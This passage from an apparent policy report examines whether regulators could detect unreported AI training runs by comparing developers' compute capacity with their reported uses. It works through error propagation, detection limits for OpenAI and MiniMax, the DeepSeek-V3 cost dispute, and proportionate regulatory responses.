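The effect may not last. Epoch AI cited an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months, and noted that at such rates it would soon match pre-training compute. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Z.ai has continued to increase post-training with GLM-5.3, which has the same architecture and number of parameters as GLM-5.2. 李 reports that the additional reinforcement learning raised its completion rate on coding tasks by more than 50%.

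As reinforcement learning grows, final runs also take more hours for the same FLOP. If reinforcement learning accounts for 10% of a run's FLOP at an MFU of 5%, and pre-training accounts for the rest at 25%, reinforcement learning takes 36% of the hours. A reviewer who applied the pre-training MFU to the whole run would underestimate its hours by 29% and attribute the missing hours to other research.

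Growing customer demand, by contrast, shifts compute towards inference, though cheaper inference offsets part of the effect. By August 2026, customers of Z.ai's cloud platform were using more than 40 times as many tokens as at the start of the year, while the cost per token had fallen by about 80%. Forty times the tokens at a fifth of the cost is eight times the spending, so a reviewer who looked only at token counts would have overestimated the growth in inference fivefold.

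Managers can also decide to move chips. MiniMax's chief executive, Yan Junjie, said in August 2026 that the company adjusts its allocation according to each model's stage, the needs of the business and the return on extra compute. According to 刘 (2026), in *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人：下一阶段拼速度和决策*, text models were then getting about four times the training resources of video models, so video would have had about a fifth of the two combined. In Denain and Wu's estimate for 2025, one video model took about 40% of the compute in final runs. The two figures may not cover the same work, but they suggest that the split of training compute between types of model can also shift considerably in a year.

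### Is there a norm?

Commercial developers use most of their research and development compute for work other than the final training runs of released models. This holds at all three companies in the comparison, but the share varies too much for an auditor to predict one company's figure from the other companies' figures.

There is little evidence on what shares are normal. The estimates for final runs cover about a year of spending at each of three developers, and none of that spending is later than September 2025. Two of the three had research budgets less than 5% of OpenAI's. The estimates also come from the same organisation and share much of their method, so a mistaken assumption about MFU or prices could affect all of them. Five sets of figures from four developers show the split between research and inference, and only OpenAI's cover two full years.

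A reviewer could reasonably expect a large commercial developer's final runs to take 5% to 25% of research and development spending, with 10% as the central value. The lower end allows for a year with small final runs and for a twofold error in MFU and price. The upper end is slightly above MiniMax's median. For a small developer that follows others closely, applying the same twofold error to MiniMax's figure would raise the upper end to about 45%.

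For inference, 25% to 60% of all compute seems defensible at a large developer. This covers OpenAI in both years and Anthropic in 2025, with some room for customers served through cloud companies. Research and development then takes the other 40% to 75%. Combining the two ranges gives these shares of the whole:

| Use | Defensible range, share of all compute spending |
|---|---|
| Final training runs | 2% to 19% |
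| Other research | 30% to 71% |
| Inference | 25% to 60% |

The three shares must add up to 100%, so a reviewer who chooses two of them has also set the third. The ranges are judgements based on a handful of cases, and the statistical evidence is too weak to attach probabilities to them.

Because these are shares of spending, they already include the cost of idle chips. If a developer reserves a cluster for research and leaves it unused for a week, that week's cost still counts as research. A reviewer who takes the expected amounts from this table should not subtract idle time again.

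A developer's own past shares are probably a better guide than the table, if the reviewer can get them and adjusts for known changes such as a large release or a jump in customers. Even then, a developer could understate its training compute by a lot and stay within the range. For example, if final runs took 20% of its research and development spending and it reported only half of that amount, its share would appear to be 10%, which is the central value.

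## How large must a residual be to stand out from the noise?

A residual is worth investigating only if it is too large to be easily explained by errors in the underlying estimates. Most of those errors have a documented range.

| Source of error | Documented range | Distance from the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet, OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.25–2.19 million H100-equivalents | about ±25% |
| Fleet, Google DeepMind, end of 2025 | 1.01–2.55 million H100-equivalents | −36% to +61% |
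| Compute bill from press reports, Anthropic, 2025 | $5.7–8.2 billion | about ±20% |
| Hourly price | $1.50–$3.00 | factor of 1.4 |
| MFU in pre-training | 15–35% | factor of 1.5 |
| MFU in reinforcement learning | 1–20% | factor of 4.5 |
| Time lost to failures | 3–5% on 32,000 GPUs, 20–56% on 100,000 | – |
| Final runs, share of research and development | 5–25% | factor of 2.2 |
| Inference, share of all compute | 25–60% | factor of 1.5 |

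A factor of 1.4 means the true value could be anywhere from the middle value divided by 1.4 to the middle value times 1.4. The ranges are not equally strict, because Epoch AI gives 90% intervals for fleets and bills, Denain and Wu give 80% intervals for price and MFU, and the last two rows are the judgements reached above.

Estimates of OpenAI's chip fleet are uncertain even though the company disclosed its power capacity. Epoch AI allows for rounding in the disclosed figure and gives a 10% chance that it includes cooling and other building equipment. Networking and other computing equipment may add 0% to 35% to the servers' own power. New chips may take between half a quarter and two quarters to enter service, which changes the share of efficient recent chips in the fleet.

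### Recent measurements of efficiency and lost time

Recent measurements support an MFU of 15% to 35%, which is lower than the 40% or 50% that analysts often assume. In a two-week review of large internal clusters at Nvidia, Pedersen and colleagues found an average training MFU of about 20%, below the 35% to 50% they consider healthy. *SIGMA* (2025), a paper from Microsoft Research, reports 21% for a large model trained on 2,048 accelerators of a new type, which matches Beam's figure for steady pre-training. When Beam's developer, Reflection, later trained the model on longer texts, MFU fell to 13.7% at 32,000 tokens and 7.7% at 512,000, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

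Failures also take up time. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of Meta's training jobs on about 32,000 GPUs made progress 95% to 97% of the time. At 100,000 GPUs, something fails every 18 minutes and restarting the whole job takes up to 10 minutes. That leaves 8 productive minutes out of 18, or 44%. Meta's new method restarts only the affected part of the cluster, which raises the figure to 80%.

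Effective utilisation can be lower on new hardware. The cluster in *SIGMA* reached 94%, which was 7.9 times its initial level and implies that it started at about 12%. The team also lost 15 days of training to one badly initialised model.

Beam makes it possible to see what such losses do to the comparison. Reflection pre-trained it on 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, or 3.23 million GPU-hours. The model uses 23.4 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives

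6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The chips have a peak speed of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second. MFU averaged 18%, and 77% of the time went into steps that Reflection kept. The hardware route therefore gives

3.23 million × 3,600 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.18 × 0.77 = 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP

The two results differ by about 8%. They are not independent, since Reflection calculated MFU from the model's own FLOP, but they show that its published figures are consistent with each other. A reviewer who didn't have the efficiency figures, and assumed an MFU of 40% with no lost time, would expect the run to take only 1.03 million GPU-hours. The other 2.2 million hours, 68% of an honestly reported run, would be counted in the residual.

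Baker and colleagues suggest that the reviewer reduce such false alarms by assuming the best MFU that developers achieve in practice, rather than a large overestimate, and by giving honest developers technical help to reach it.

Reinforcement learning is harder to convert because some chips generate attempts while others, the trainers, update the model. *ThunderSync* (Kang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trainer MFU between 11.5% and 51%, depending on the model, the chip and the schedule. For one model on the same chips, better scheduling raised it from 24% to 46%. These figures exclude the generating chips, which made up half the chips in the main test. Generating chips also sit idle while a few long answers finish. In the workloads tested in *TAILROLL* (2026), they were idle for 17% to 57% of the generation time.

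Reflection used about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks of reinforcement learning on Beam. That is roughly 7.1 million GPU-hours, more than twice the pre-training total. At an MFU of 1%, those hours would yield 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP, and at 20%, 1.1 × 10^25. So a reviewer who knew the hours exactly still couldn't tell whether reinforcement learning used a sixth as much compute as pre-training or more than three times as much.

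Small research jobs may be the least efficient. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) covers a university cluster of 319 GPUs, where half the jobs kept the chips' processors less than 5% busy on average. A company that pays by the hour probably does better, but nobody has published a comparable figure for a leading developer's experiments.

### How the errors combine

When a reviewer multiplies or divides estimates, their relative errors combine. If each estimate is uncertain by a factor f, and the errors are independent, the combined factor F follows from

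**(ln F)² = (ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + …**

For example, Epoch AI's ranges for the number of chips, duration and price in GPT-4.5's training cost correspond to factors of 1.58, 1.35 and 1.41. Multiplying all the low values and then all the high ones gave $130 million to $1.19 billion. The formula gives a combined factor of 1.9, so the range at the same level of confidence is about $205 million to $750 million. Small percentage errors can be combined directly, so errors of 10% and 20% give √(10² + 20²), or about 22%.

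Adding or subtracting estimates works differently, because the errors combine in absolute terms:

**E = √(e₁² + e₂² + …)**

Here each e is an error in accelerator-hours. Subtracting one total from the other gives a smaller number but doesn't reduce the errors. The hypothetical developer in the first table had a capacity of 876 million accelerator-hours and 845 million hours of reported and expected uses, leaving a residual of 31 million. Suppose the reviewer knows both totals to within 10%, which is better than most of the ranges above. The errors are then 88 million and 85 million hours, and they combine to 122 million. The residual is 31 million hours, give or take 122 million, so the reviewer can't tell whether it is positive.

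The calculation assumes that the errors in the two totals are independent. If both totals were 10% too high for the same reason, the residual would be only 10% too high.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Some errors vary over time. Power figures may be rounded up one year and down the next, and the error from booking an invoice in the wrong quarter cancels out over the year. Other errors, such as a wrong assumption about MFU or contract prices, push every quarter's result in the same direction. If OpenAI's power figures include cooling, every estimate based on them is too high.

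If the random error in one quarter is r and the shared error is s, both as percentages, the error in the total for n equal quarters is

**√(r² ÷ n + s²)**

If the error that varies independently each quarter and the error that stays the same are both 20%, the combined error is 28% for one quarter, 22% for a year and 21% for four years. It never falls below 20%, however long the reviewer keeps records.

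More data therefore helps detect a developer that hides a steady fraction of its training, but only if that fraction exceeds the shared error. A single hidden run stands out better over a short period, as GPT-4.5 did. As a share of one quarter's capacity, the error in this example is 28% over a quarter and 89% over the year.

Comparing one quarter with the next removes much of the shared error, because a constant bias affects both. But fleets and workloads change so quickly that the reviewer has to decide how much of any jump was normal growth.

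### A hidden run at OpenAI

OpenAI's 2025 fleet is a hard case for the check. The capacity calculation has three steps:

1. An average of 900,000 H100-equivalents over 8,760 hours gives 7.88 billion accelerator-hours.
2. At 16-bit peak speed and 35% utilisation, each hour delivers 989 × 10^12 × 3,600 × 0.35 = 1.25 × 10^18 FLOP.
3. Multiplying the two gives 9.8 × 10^27 FLOP, or roughly 10^28.

A hidden run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law, would take 80 million accelerator-hours, about 1% of the total. The fleet estimate alone is uncertain by about 25%, or 2 billion hours. That is enough for 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, some 25 times the hidden run. (The 25% applies to the year-end fleet, but most of its causes would affect the estimates for both ends of the year, so the average is probably about as uncertain.)

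A second estimate of the fleet would not help much. Epoch AI's estimate from spending has an error of nearly 40%. If its errors were independent of those in the power-based estimate, combining the two would reduce the fleet error from 25% to about 21%. A lower MFU would make the run slightly easier to detect, because it would need more hours. Even at 20% MFU, the run would take 140 million hours, less than 2% of the total.

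The reviewer also has to subtract the other uses. The errors below are illustrative but in line with the documented ranges. Inference takes half of capacity, as Epoch AI reports for 2025, with the same 20% error that Epoch allows for Anthropic's bill. Other research takes 90% of the remaining half.

| | Billion accelerator-hours | Error | Error in billion hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 7.88 | 25% | 1.97 |
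| Inference | 3.94 | 20% | 0.79 |
| Other research | 3.55 | 25% | 0.89 |
| Reported final runs | 0.39 | 50% | 0.20 |
| **Residual** | **0** | – | **2.31** |

The 2.31 billion hours come from the square root of the sum of the squared errors. This figure is too low because it leaves out the error in the price used to convert spending on inference and research into hours.

The reviewer has to decide how many mistakes are acceptable before turning the combined error E into a detection limit. If the errors are 90% ranges, an honest developer's residual will exceed E about one time in twenty, so E is a reasonable investigation threshold. The reviewer would still miss a hidden run of size E half the time, since the errors are as likely to shrink the residual as to enlarge it, but would catch a run twice as large about 19 times out of 20. Nuclear inspectors set their limits with similar statistics.

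**smallest detectable run = 2 × E × FLOP per accelerator-hour**

For OpenAI this gives 2 × 2.31 billion × 1.25 × 10^18, or 5.8 × 10^27 FLOP. A hidden run would have to use more than half the fleet for the whole year before the reviewer could reliably notice it.

Exact accelerator-hours lower the limit, but by less than one might hope:

| What the reviewer knows | E, billion hours | Smallest detectable run |
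|---|---|---|
| Public estimates only | 2.31 | 5.8 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Exact total hours | 1.20 | 3.0 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Exact hours for the total, inference and reported runs | 0.39 | 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP |

The last row assumes that the reviewer can estimate the computing used for other research to within about 11%, and that nothing else adds error. Even then, the detection limit is ten times California's threshold. To detect a run of 10^26 FLOP, the reviewer would have to know within about 1% how much computing OpenAI's other research should have taken, which a more careful chip count wouldn't show.

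The detection limits above apply only if the reviewer estimates other research in hours, from evidence such as earlier periods or the number of researchers. If research and inference are instead expressed as shares of the fleet, an error in the fleet estimate largely cancels out, but the check becomes almost useless for detecting unreported training. If the reviewer always expects 90% of research and development hours to go to other research, the residual can never exceed the remaining 10%, or 0.39 billion hours. If OpenAI reported that amount, the residual would be zero whatever else it had trained, as in the breakdown of its 2024 spending.

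### A ceiling for small developers

The check is much more useful for a company the size of MiniMax, with its $141 million bill for research and development compute. MiniMax rents all of this compute, according to Denain and Wu, so the bill should cover everything. Their ranges for price and MFU limit what the money could have bought:

| | Least computing | Most computing |
|---|---|---|
| Price per accelerator-hour | $3.00 | $1.50 |
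| Hours for $141 million | 47 million | 94 million |
| MFU | 15% | 35% |
| FLOP per hour | 5.3 × 10^17 | 1.25 × 10^18 |
| **Total FLOP** | **2.5 × 10^25** | **1.2 × 10^26** |

This rules out a run of 10^27 FLOP, which would need more than eight times the higher total. The assumptions about efficiency hardly affect this conclusion. At $1.50 an hour, chips running nonstop at their full 8-bit peak speed would deliver 6.7 × 10^26 FLOP, and no real training run comes close to that efficiency.

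The test works because it involves no subtraction. The reviewer does not need to know how much research or inference is normal, only the whole bill, the lowest plausible price and the highest plausible MFU:

**largest possible run = bill ÷ lowest price × FLOP per hour at the highest MFU**

A run of 10^26 FLOP is also almost ruled out. MiniMax would have needed cheap chips and high efficiency, and even then the run would have taken over 80% of the higher total. The company's known final runs took very roughly 10^25 FLOP, so hardly any compute would have been left for experiments.

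To look for smaller hidden runs, the reviewer has to go back to subtracting estimated costs from the total. A run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, would take between 9% and 40% of MiniMax's total. The known final runs cost about $32 million, give or take roughly $24 million because the price and MFU are uncertain. If the reviewer could also estimate the cost of other research to within 10%, or $11 million, the combined error would be about $27 million. The smallest detectable run would then cost $53 million, which buys about 2 × 10^25 FLOP at the middle price and MFU. The check could find a hidden run well below California's threshold, but it would often miss one at the EU's.

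A ceiling on training compute is reliable only if the bill it is based on is complete. Z.ai's disclosed total leaves out the equipment it owns, so a ceiling based on that total would be too low. The assumptions also need regular updating. Epoch AI estimates that Meta paid as little as $1.20 per H100-equivalent hour under long contracts in 2025. At that price and an MFU of 60%, a 16-bit run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $56 million, and 8-bit training could halve that. A regulator could reasonably conclude that a developer with a complete annual compute bill of $20 million had not trained such a model at 2025 prices, but could not rule it out for a developer with a bill of $100 million.

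The ceiling test becomes less useful as a developer's spending grows. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At $2 an hour and an MFU of 35%, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $160 million, which is 37% of Anthropic's 2023 spending but only 0.4% of a year's spending at the 2026 rate.

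## What can an unexplained residual mean?

A residual above the investigation threshold means only that some accelerator-hours have no explanation yet. The reviewer may have measured something badly or expected too little ordinary work. The developer may count training differently or may have left out training that it should have reported. The size of the residual is rarely enough to tell which of these four explanations applies, but its history can help. The patterns below are expected from how each kind of work uses chips, and nobody has derived them from real reviews.

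| Group | Explanation | Likely pattern over time | Document that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Wrong price, MFU or fleet size | Same sign every quarter, growing with the fleet | Suppliers' invoices, chip inventory |
| Measurement error | Hours assigned to the wrong period | A positive quarter next to a negative one | Contract start dates, dated job logs |
| Ordinary use | Failed runs | A burst that stops suddenly, often before a second attempt | Job logs, incident reports |
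| Ordinary use | Unreleased models | Weeks of steady use, then no release | Saved model versions, internal test results |
| Ordinary use | Synthetic data | A rise shortly before a declared run | Data-generation logs |
| Ordinary use | Internal use of models | Steady growth, unrelated to sales | Token counts for internal accounts |
| Ordinary use | Idle reservations | A jump when a site opens, then a decline | Scheduler logs, electricity readings |
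| Counting differences | Work outside the developer's definition of training | A similar fraction of each reported figure | Written counting method, itemised compute report |
| Unreported training | A reportable run left out | Weeks of steady use at one site, then a model that the declared runs can't explain | Job logs, saved model versions |

### Telling the explanations apart

Reviewers should first rule out errors in their own inputs. If one wrong input caused the residual, correcting it should shrink the residual in every quarter. Some input errors also produce a residual that changes over time in a recognisable way. A reviewer who uses the year-end fleet instead of the year's average gets a large false residual while the fleet is growing fast, and almost none once growth stops. OpenAI's power figures might also include the chips on which Microsoft serves OpenAI's models, though Epoch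 AI thinks this unlikely. If they do, Microsoft was using up to a fifth of the apparent fleet, and the false residual would rise and fall with Microsoft's sales.

A steady residual does not rule out concealment, though. A company that hid the same fraction of its training every quarter would also have a steady residual, so the reviewer still needs the invoices.

Ordinary compute use is easy to underestimate because even small projects lose track of some of it. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) itemises the $7,703 cost of a month of research by AI agents under human direction. It counts 2,020 GPU-hours, but some jobs had no central log, and an alternative method gives 2,146, about 6% more. The count also leaves out a warm-up period on a shared cluster and any time when the project held chips without using them. A reviewer who compared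 the count with the hours held would have found a residual even though nothing improper had happened.

The agents in that project processed 75.1 billion tokens with DeepSeek's models, at a list price of about $3,300, while the GPU time for the experiments cost about $4,000. List prices include the seller's margin, so the agents' share of the computing was probably smaller than their share of the cost. Still, a large developer whose own agents do much of its research could use a lot of compute running them, and an estimate of inference based on customer revenue would miss all of that compute.

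It is also easy to omit models that a developer builds for particular customers and never releases publicly. Denain and Wu left these out of their comparison of three companies. They expected little effect because the companies probably made such models with a small amount of extra training on released ones.

Failed runs and unreleased models are the hardest ordinary uses of compute to distinguish from hidden training, because the chips do the same work. The reviewer has to find out whether the developer abandoned the model or reused its weights in a later product.

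The reviewer can test for a counting difference by asking the developer to recalculate its figure under the broadest plausible definition of training. If the residual disappears, the reviewer has no missing run to look for. The developer may still have used a narrower definition than the law allows, but that is a separate legal question.

Training that a developer should have reported would look like any other large run, with thousands of chips busy for weeks. A reviewer could identify it from the job logs, but the developer controls those, so the reviewer may also need to talk to staff. Baker and colleagues say the people likely to know about an undeclared run include the engineers who worked on it, the executives who ordered it and the managers of the cluster. A reviewer who finds such a run still has to check whether a reporting duty applied, since EU law exempts some models that a company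 uses only for research.

### When the residual is negative

A negative residual means that the reported training and the expected other uses need more hours than the fleet could supply. Often the reviewer has overestimated research or inference. But if the reported training alone exceeds the fleet's capacity, the developer has chips that the reviewer doesn't know about, the fleet estimate is wrong, or the reported figure is too high.

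Unseen chips are a realistic explanation in China, where US export controls restrict purchases of advanced Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's computing power. If a reviewer counted only the legal chips, Chinese developers together could truthfully report using about 50% more compute than those chips could supply.

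Epoch AI found part of its evidence on chip smuggling in trade statistics. China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion of servers to China. The $3.2 billion difference is consistent with smuggling, but it can't show which companies received the chips.

If a developer has chips the reviewer hasn't seen, the shortfall should persist and widen as the developer adds more of them. Rental contracts, customs records or a physical count could confirm that these chips exist. If the shortfall comes from a wrong fleet estimate, it should disappear once the reviewer obtains the owner's inventory.

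An overstated claim is more likely to concern a single well-publicised model. The developer may want to impress investors, or its software may have overcounted. If the model's weights are public, the claim can be quickly checked using the rule that training compute in FLOP is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. A model with 10 billion parameters and a reported 10^26 FLOP would have needed about 1,700 trillion tokens, more than 100 times as many as DeepSeek reported for V3. Checking the developer's log of the run could then reveal whether the mistake was in the FLOP count or elsewhere.

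### The dispute over DeepSeek-V3

The best-known argument of this kind concerns DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that the hedge fund High-Flyer set up in 2023. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the chip time for the company's new language model, and converts it to dollars at an assumed rental price:

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
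| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **Total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |

DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 H800s, so training V3 would have taken about 57 days. The V3 report states that the $5.6 million cost excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. Many people then compared the $5.6 million with the billions that American developers were spending.

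The hours are plausible for the model DeepSeek described. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Over the pre-training hours, that implies an MFU of 35% against the chip's 16-bit peak, or 17% against its 8-bit peak. DeepSeek used a mixture of formats, so the appropriate figure is between the two. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses its own formulas to predict 2.5 million hours, about 10% below the reported total. It assumes about 13.4 trillion tokens, based on a rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter.

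Neither calculation checks how many tokens DeepSeek used, since the first relies on the company's own count and the second on the number that the rule of thumb recommends. Dario Amodei, who runs the rival developer Anthropic, noted in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that outsiders can verify V3's size but not its token count. If DeepSeek had understated the tokens and the hours by the same proportion, the first calculation would have given the same MFU.

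Outside estimates of the company's fleet varied widely. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a post from the research firm SemiAnalysis, put it at around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. These included about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, with many more H20s on order. The H20 is a slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules. High-Flyer had also bought 10,000 A100s in 2021.

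In Geopolitechs' *An Informative Closed-Door Discussion on DeepSeek*, participants in a private Chinese discussion thought 50,000 chips was far too high. They put DeepSeek's fleet at about 10,000 A100s and possibly 3,000 H800s.

The table below compares the two estimates over a full year, assuming that the other 30,000 Hopper chips were H20s, each with about 15% of an H100's peak speed. Both fleets include the A100s.

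| | Smaller estimate | Larger estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet, in H100-equivalents | 6,200 | 27,600 |
| Capacity over a year, in accelerator-hours | 54 million | 242 million |
| V3's share of capacity | 5.2% | 1.2% |
| Remainder, in runs the size of V3 | 18 | 86 |

Either fleet was large enough for V3's reported training run. Even 3,000 H800s could have supplied 4.1 million GPU-hours in 57 days, so there is no shortfall to explain.

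The remainder is very large in both cases, but it has plenty of ordinary explanations. DeepSeek released another model, V2, in May 2024, and the company also needed chips for experiments and for serving users. According to Patel and colleagues, High-Flyer used the same chips for trading. Some of the H20s may also have arrived too late to be used much in 2024. Even so, a remainder of 18 to 86 runs is large enough to include a longer V3 run than DeepSeek reported, or other large models that it never disclosed. The fleet estimates don't show that either happened.

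The $5.6 million reported for V3 looks reasonable, although many readers have contrasted it with DeepSeek's total spending on servers. Patel and colleagues estimated that the servers cost $1.6 billion to buy and $944 million to operate, or about $2.5 billion in total. V3 used 2,048 of the 50,000 chips for 57 days. If the $2.5 billion covered five years and every chip cost the same, V3's share would be about $3 million. The H800s used for V3 probably cost more than H20s, so the true share would be higher.

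Much of the argument was about what DeepSeek's figure meant. Patel and colleagues called it "wrong" as a training cost because it left out research and the full cost of owning the hardware, though DeepSeek had itself said that it excluded earlier research. They also described the figure as the cost of pre-training alone, but it includes the later training stages, which took about 4% of the hours.

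Amodei accepted $5.6 million as the probable cost of the run. He thought the other chips went to research, to larger models that weren't ready and to runs that needed more than one attempt. He valued the reported 50,000 chips at about $1 billion and concluded that DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from that of American developers. He was not a neutral observer, since he ran a competitor and was arguing for stricter export controls. He also corrected earlier interviews in which he had described the chips as 50,000 H100s. On the assumptions in the table, that error would roughly double the estimate of the Hopper chips' computing power.

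### What later disclosures settled

In September 2025, DeepSeek reported that turning V3 into R1 cost $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. A Reuters report carried by CTV News adds that R1 trained for 80 hours on 512 H800s.

Those two figures also leave a small residual. At $2 per chip per hour, 80 hours on 512 chips cost about $82,000, which is $212,000 less than the $294,000 figure. The difference arises because the $294,000 also covers an experimental predecessor called R1-Zero and the generation of training data.

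DeepSeek's disclosure that training R1 cost $294,000 weakened one argument for a large hidden fleet. Patel and colleagues had suspected that DeepSeek kept quiet about R1's compute because disclosing it would reveal more chips than the company admitted to having. At $2 per chip-hour, $294,000 buys 147,000 chip-hours, which V3's cluster could supply in three days. However, the figure comes from DeepSeek and apparently leaves out preparatory experiments.

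DeepSeek also acknowledged for the first time that it owned A100s, and said it had used them to prepare for R1 with a smaller model. This supports the view that some of the remainder was research on other chips. Whether the company had H100s remained in dispute. US officials told Reuters that it had obtained "large volumes" of them despite the export controls, while Nvidia said DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

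In July 2026, minutes leaked from a meeting between investors and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang said that the company could "acquire some noncompliant chips". This contradicts the participants in the Chinese discussion, who believed that DeepSeek had bought none. But neither Liang nor the company had confirmed the minutes when Yicai published *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, and Bloomberg had not verified them, according to its report in Fortune (2026). The remark, as ChinaTalk reports it, gives no number or date, so it doesn't show how many chips DeepSeek had when it trained V3.

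These disclosures confirm that DeepSeek did research outside the V3 budget, but they don't establish how many chips it had or how many tokens it used in the run. An inventory and complete job logs for 2024 could establish both. The reported run was a third of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold, and the argument was about cost and export controls, so the case didn't show whether a reviewer could catch a developer evading a reporting duty.

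### What a flag does to the odds

A reviewer also has to consider how common underreporting is. In a made-up example with 1,000 developers, 5% underreport their training compute, and the check flags 60% of those and 20% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underreporting | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Honest | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| **Total** | **220** | **780** | **1,000** |

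Of the 220 flagged developers, 30 underreport, so a flag raises the chance that a developer is underreporting from 5% to about 14%. About 86% of flagged developers are still honest. Without a flag, the chance of underreporting falls to about 2.6%.

The result depends on how much more often the check flags underreporters than honest developers. Here it flags them three times as often. In the earlier example of OpenAI's 2025 fleet, with only public estimates, a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP would hardly change the residual. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the check would flag about 5.6% of developers with such a run and 5% of those without one. A flag would then raise the chance of underreporting from 5% to only 5.6%.

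Records can separate underreporters from honest developers much better. Suppose the reviewer asks all 220 flagged developers for supporting documents. If 80% of the underreporters and 10% of the honest developers can't explain their residuals, 24 underreporters and 19 honest developers remain. The chance that a remaining developer underreported is now 56%, which is a much better reason for a costly investigation.

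A second flag in the next quarter is weaker evidence than a failed request for documents, because a lasting error, such as a wrong price, can cause an honest developer to be flagged every time.

Nobody knows what share of developers underreport, so a reviewer would have to start by judging how likely it is that a given developer did. That starting estimate could reasonably be higher for a developer whose reported total is just below a legal threshold, because it has more reason to underreport than one far above it.

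### A proportionate response

Baker and colleagues set out a series of increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings. They wrote these for states checking compliance with an international agreement, but most could also work for a regulator and a developer.

The regulator would first give the developer the calculation behind the compute residual and ask for an explanation with supporting records. Baker and colleagues point to arms control, where permanent consultative commissions have helped resolve misunderstandings. A standing contact at each developer could serve the same purpose, and might resolve many residuals by correcting a price or supplying a missing contract.

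If the developer's answer is inadequate, the regulator next conducts a focused investigation. It might choose the site and months with the largest residual, recount the chips, examine a larger sample of jobs and interview the people who ran them. This is too expensive to do everywhere, but Baker and colleagues see some benefit in the expense, because it gives developers a reason to keep careful records to avoid an investigation.

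The regulator could then turn to more intrusive checks. Baker and colleagues suggest that compliance tests should normally reveal as little as a yes or no, to protect trade secrets. During an escalated investigation, the tests could disclose more, and more people could inspect the developer's declarations, starting with its own relevant employees. As a last resort, outside inspectors could read the code itself.

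Baker and colleagues would reserve a precautionary pause, in which the developer turns off some or all of its clusters, for extreme cases. At $2 per chip-hour, stopping 100,000 H100s wastes $4.8 million of chip time a day, not counting any harm to customers. An unexplained residual alone seems far too weak as evidence to justify a pause.

They also consider partial penalties, which could deter a party from committing many small violations that are each too ambiguous to prove. Penalising developers for being flagged would be hard to defend when most flagged companies are honest, as in the illustration. Penalising them for refusing to provide records is easier to justify, and Baker and colleagues suggest that a refusal to cooperate could itself count as a procedural violation.

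### The burden on honest developers

Developers could object that their research is too irregular for this kind of monitoring. DeepSeek may be an example. According to ChinaTalk's account of the leaked minutes, its management tries to keep assigned tasks below half of employees' working time, and researchers choose their own projects for the rest, as long as compute is available. A reviewer could hardly predict how many hours such a company will spend on experiments next quarter.

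If the check flags 20% of honest developers each quarter, and the flags are independent, an honest developer has a 59% chance of being flagged at least once in a year. Raising the investigation threshold until only 5% of honest developers exceed it would lower that chance to 19%. But if the errors follow a normal distribution, the check would then catch 29% of underreporters instead of 60%.

The regulator could also reduce the number of questions in other ways. It could ask only once a year unless a residual is unusually large, and ignore any residual too small to contain a reportable run (about 8 million H100-hours for 10^25 FLOP at an MFU of 35%). It could keep explanations on file so that a developer doesn't have to explain the same chip discount every quarter.

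Developers whose research is irregular should still be able to show how they used their chip-hours, since a company hiding a training run would also claim that its research was irregular. Job logs that record the project, the number of chips and the start and end times would show most of this, without anyone having to predict the research.

Confidentiality is a more serious concern than the paperwork. A list of experiments could reveal a developer's plans to competitors, and companies can react strongly to leaks. According to Fortune, DeepSeek suspended a funding round partly because online reports of what its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told investors frustrated him. The regulator could limit this risk by first asking for chip-hours by broad category, then requesting details of particular jobs only if those totals leave a large residual.

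## How well have similar checks worked in auditing, taxation and nuclear safeguards?

No regulator is known to have checked an AI developer's reported training compute against its total capacity, so evidence on how well this might work has to come from older fields. Financial auditors, tax authorities, electricity companies and nuclear inspectors all check declared figures against estimates based on other measurements, with very uneven results.

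### Errors that analytical review finds first

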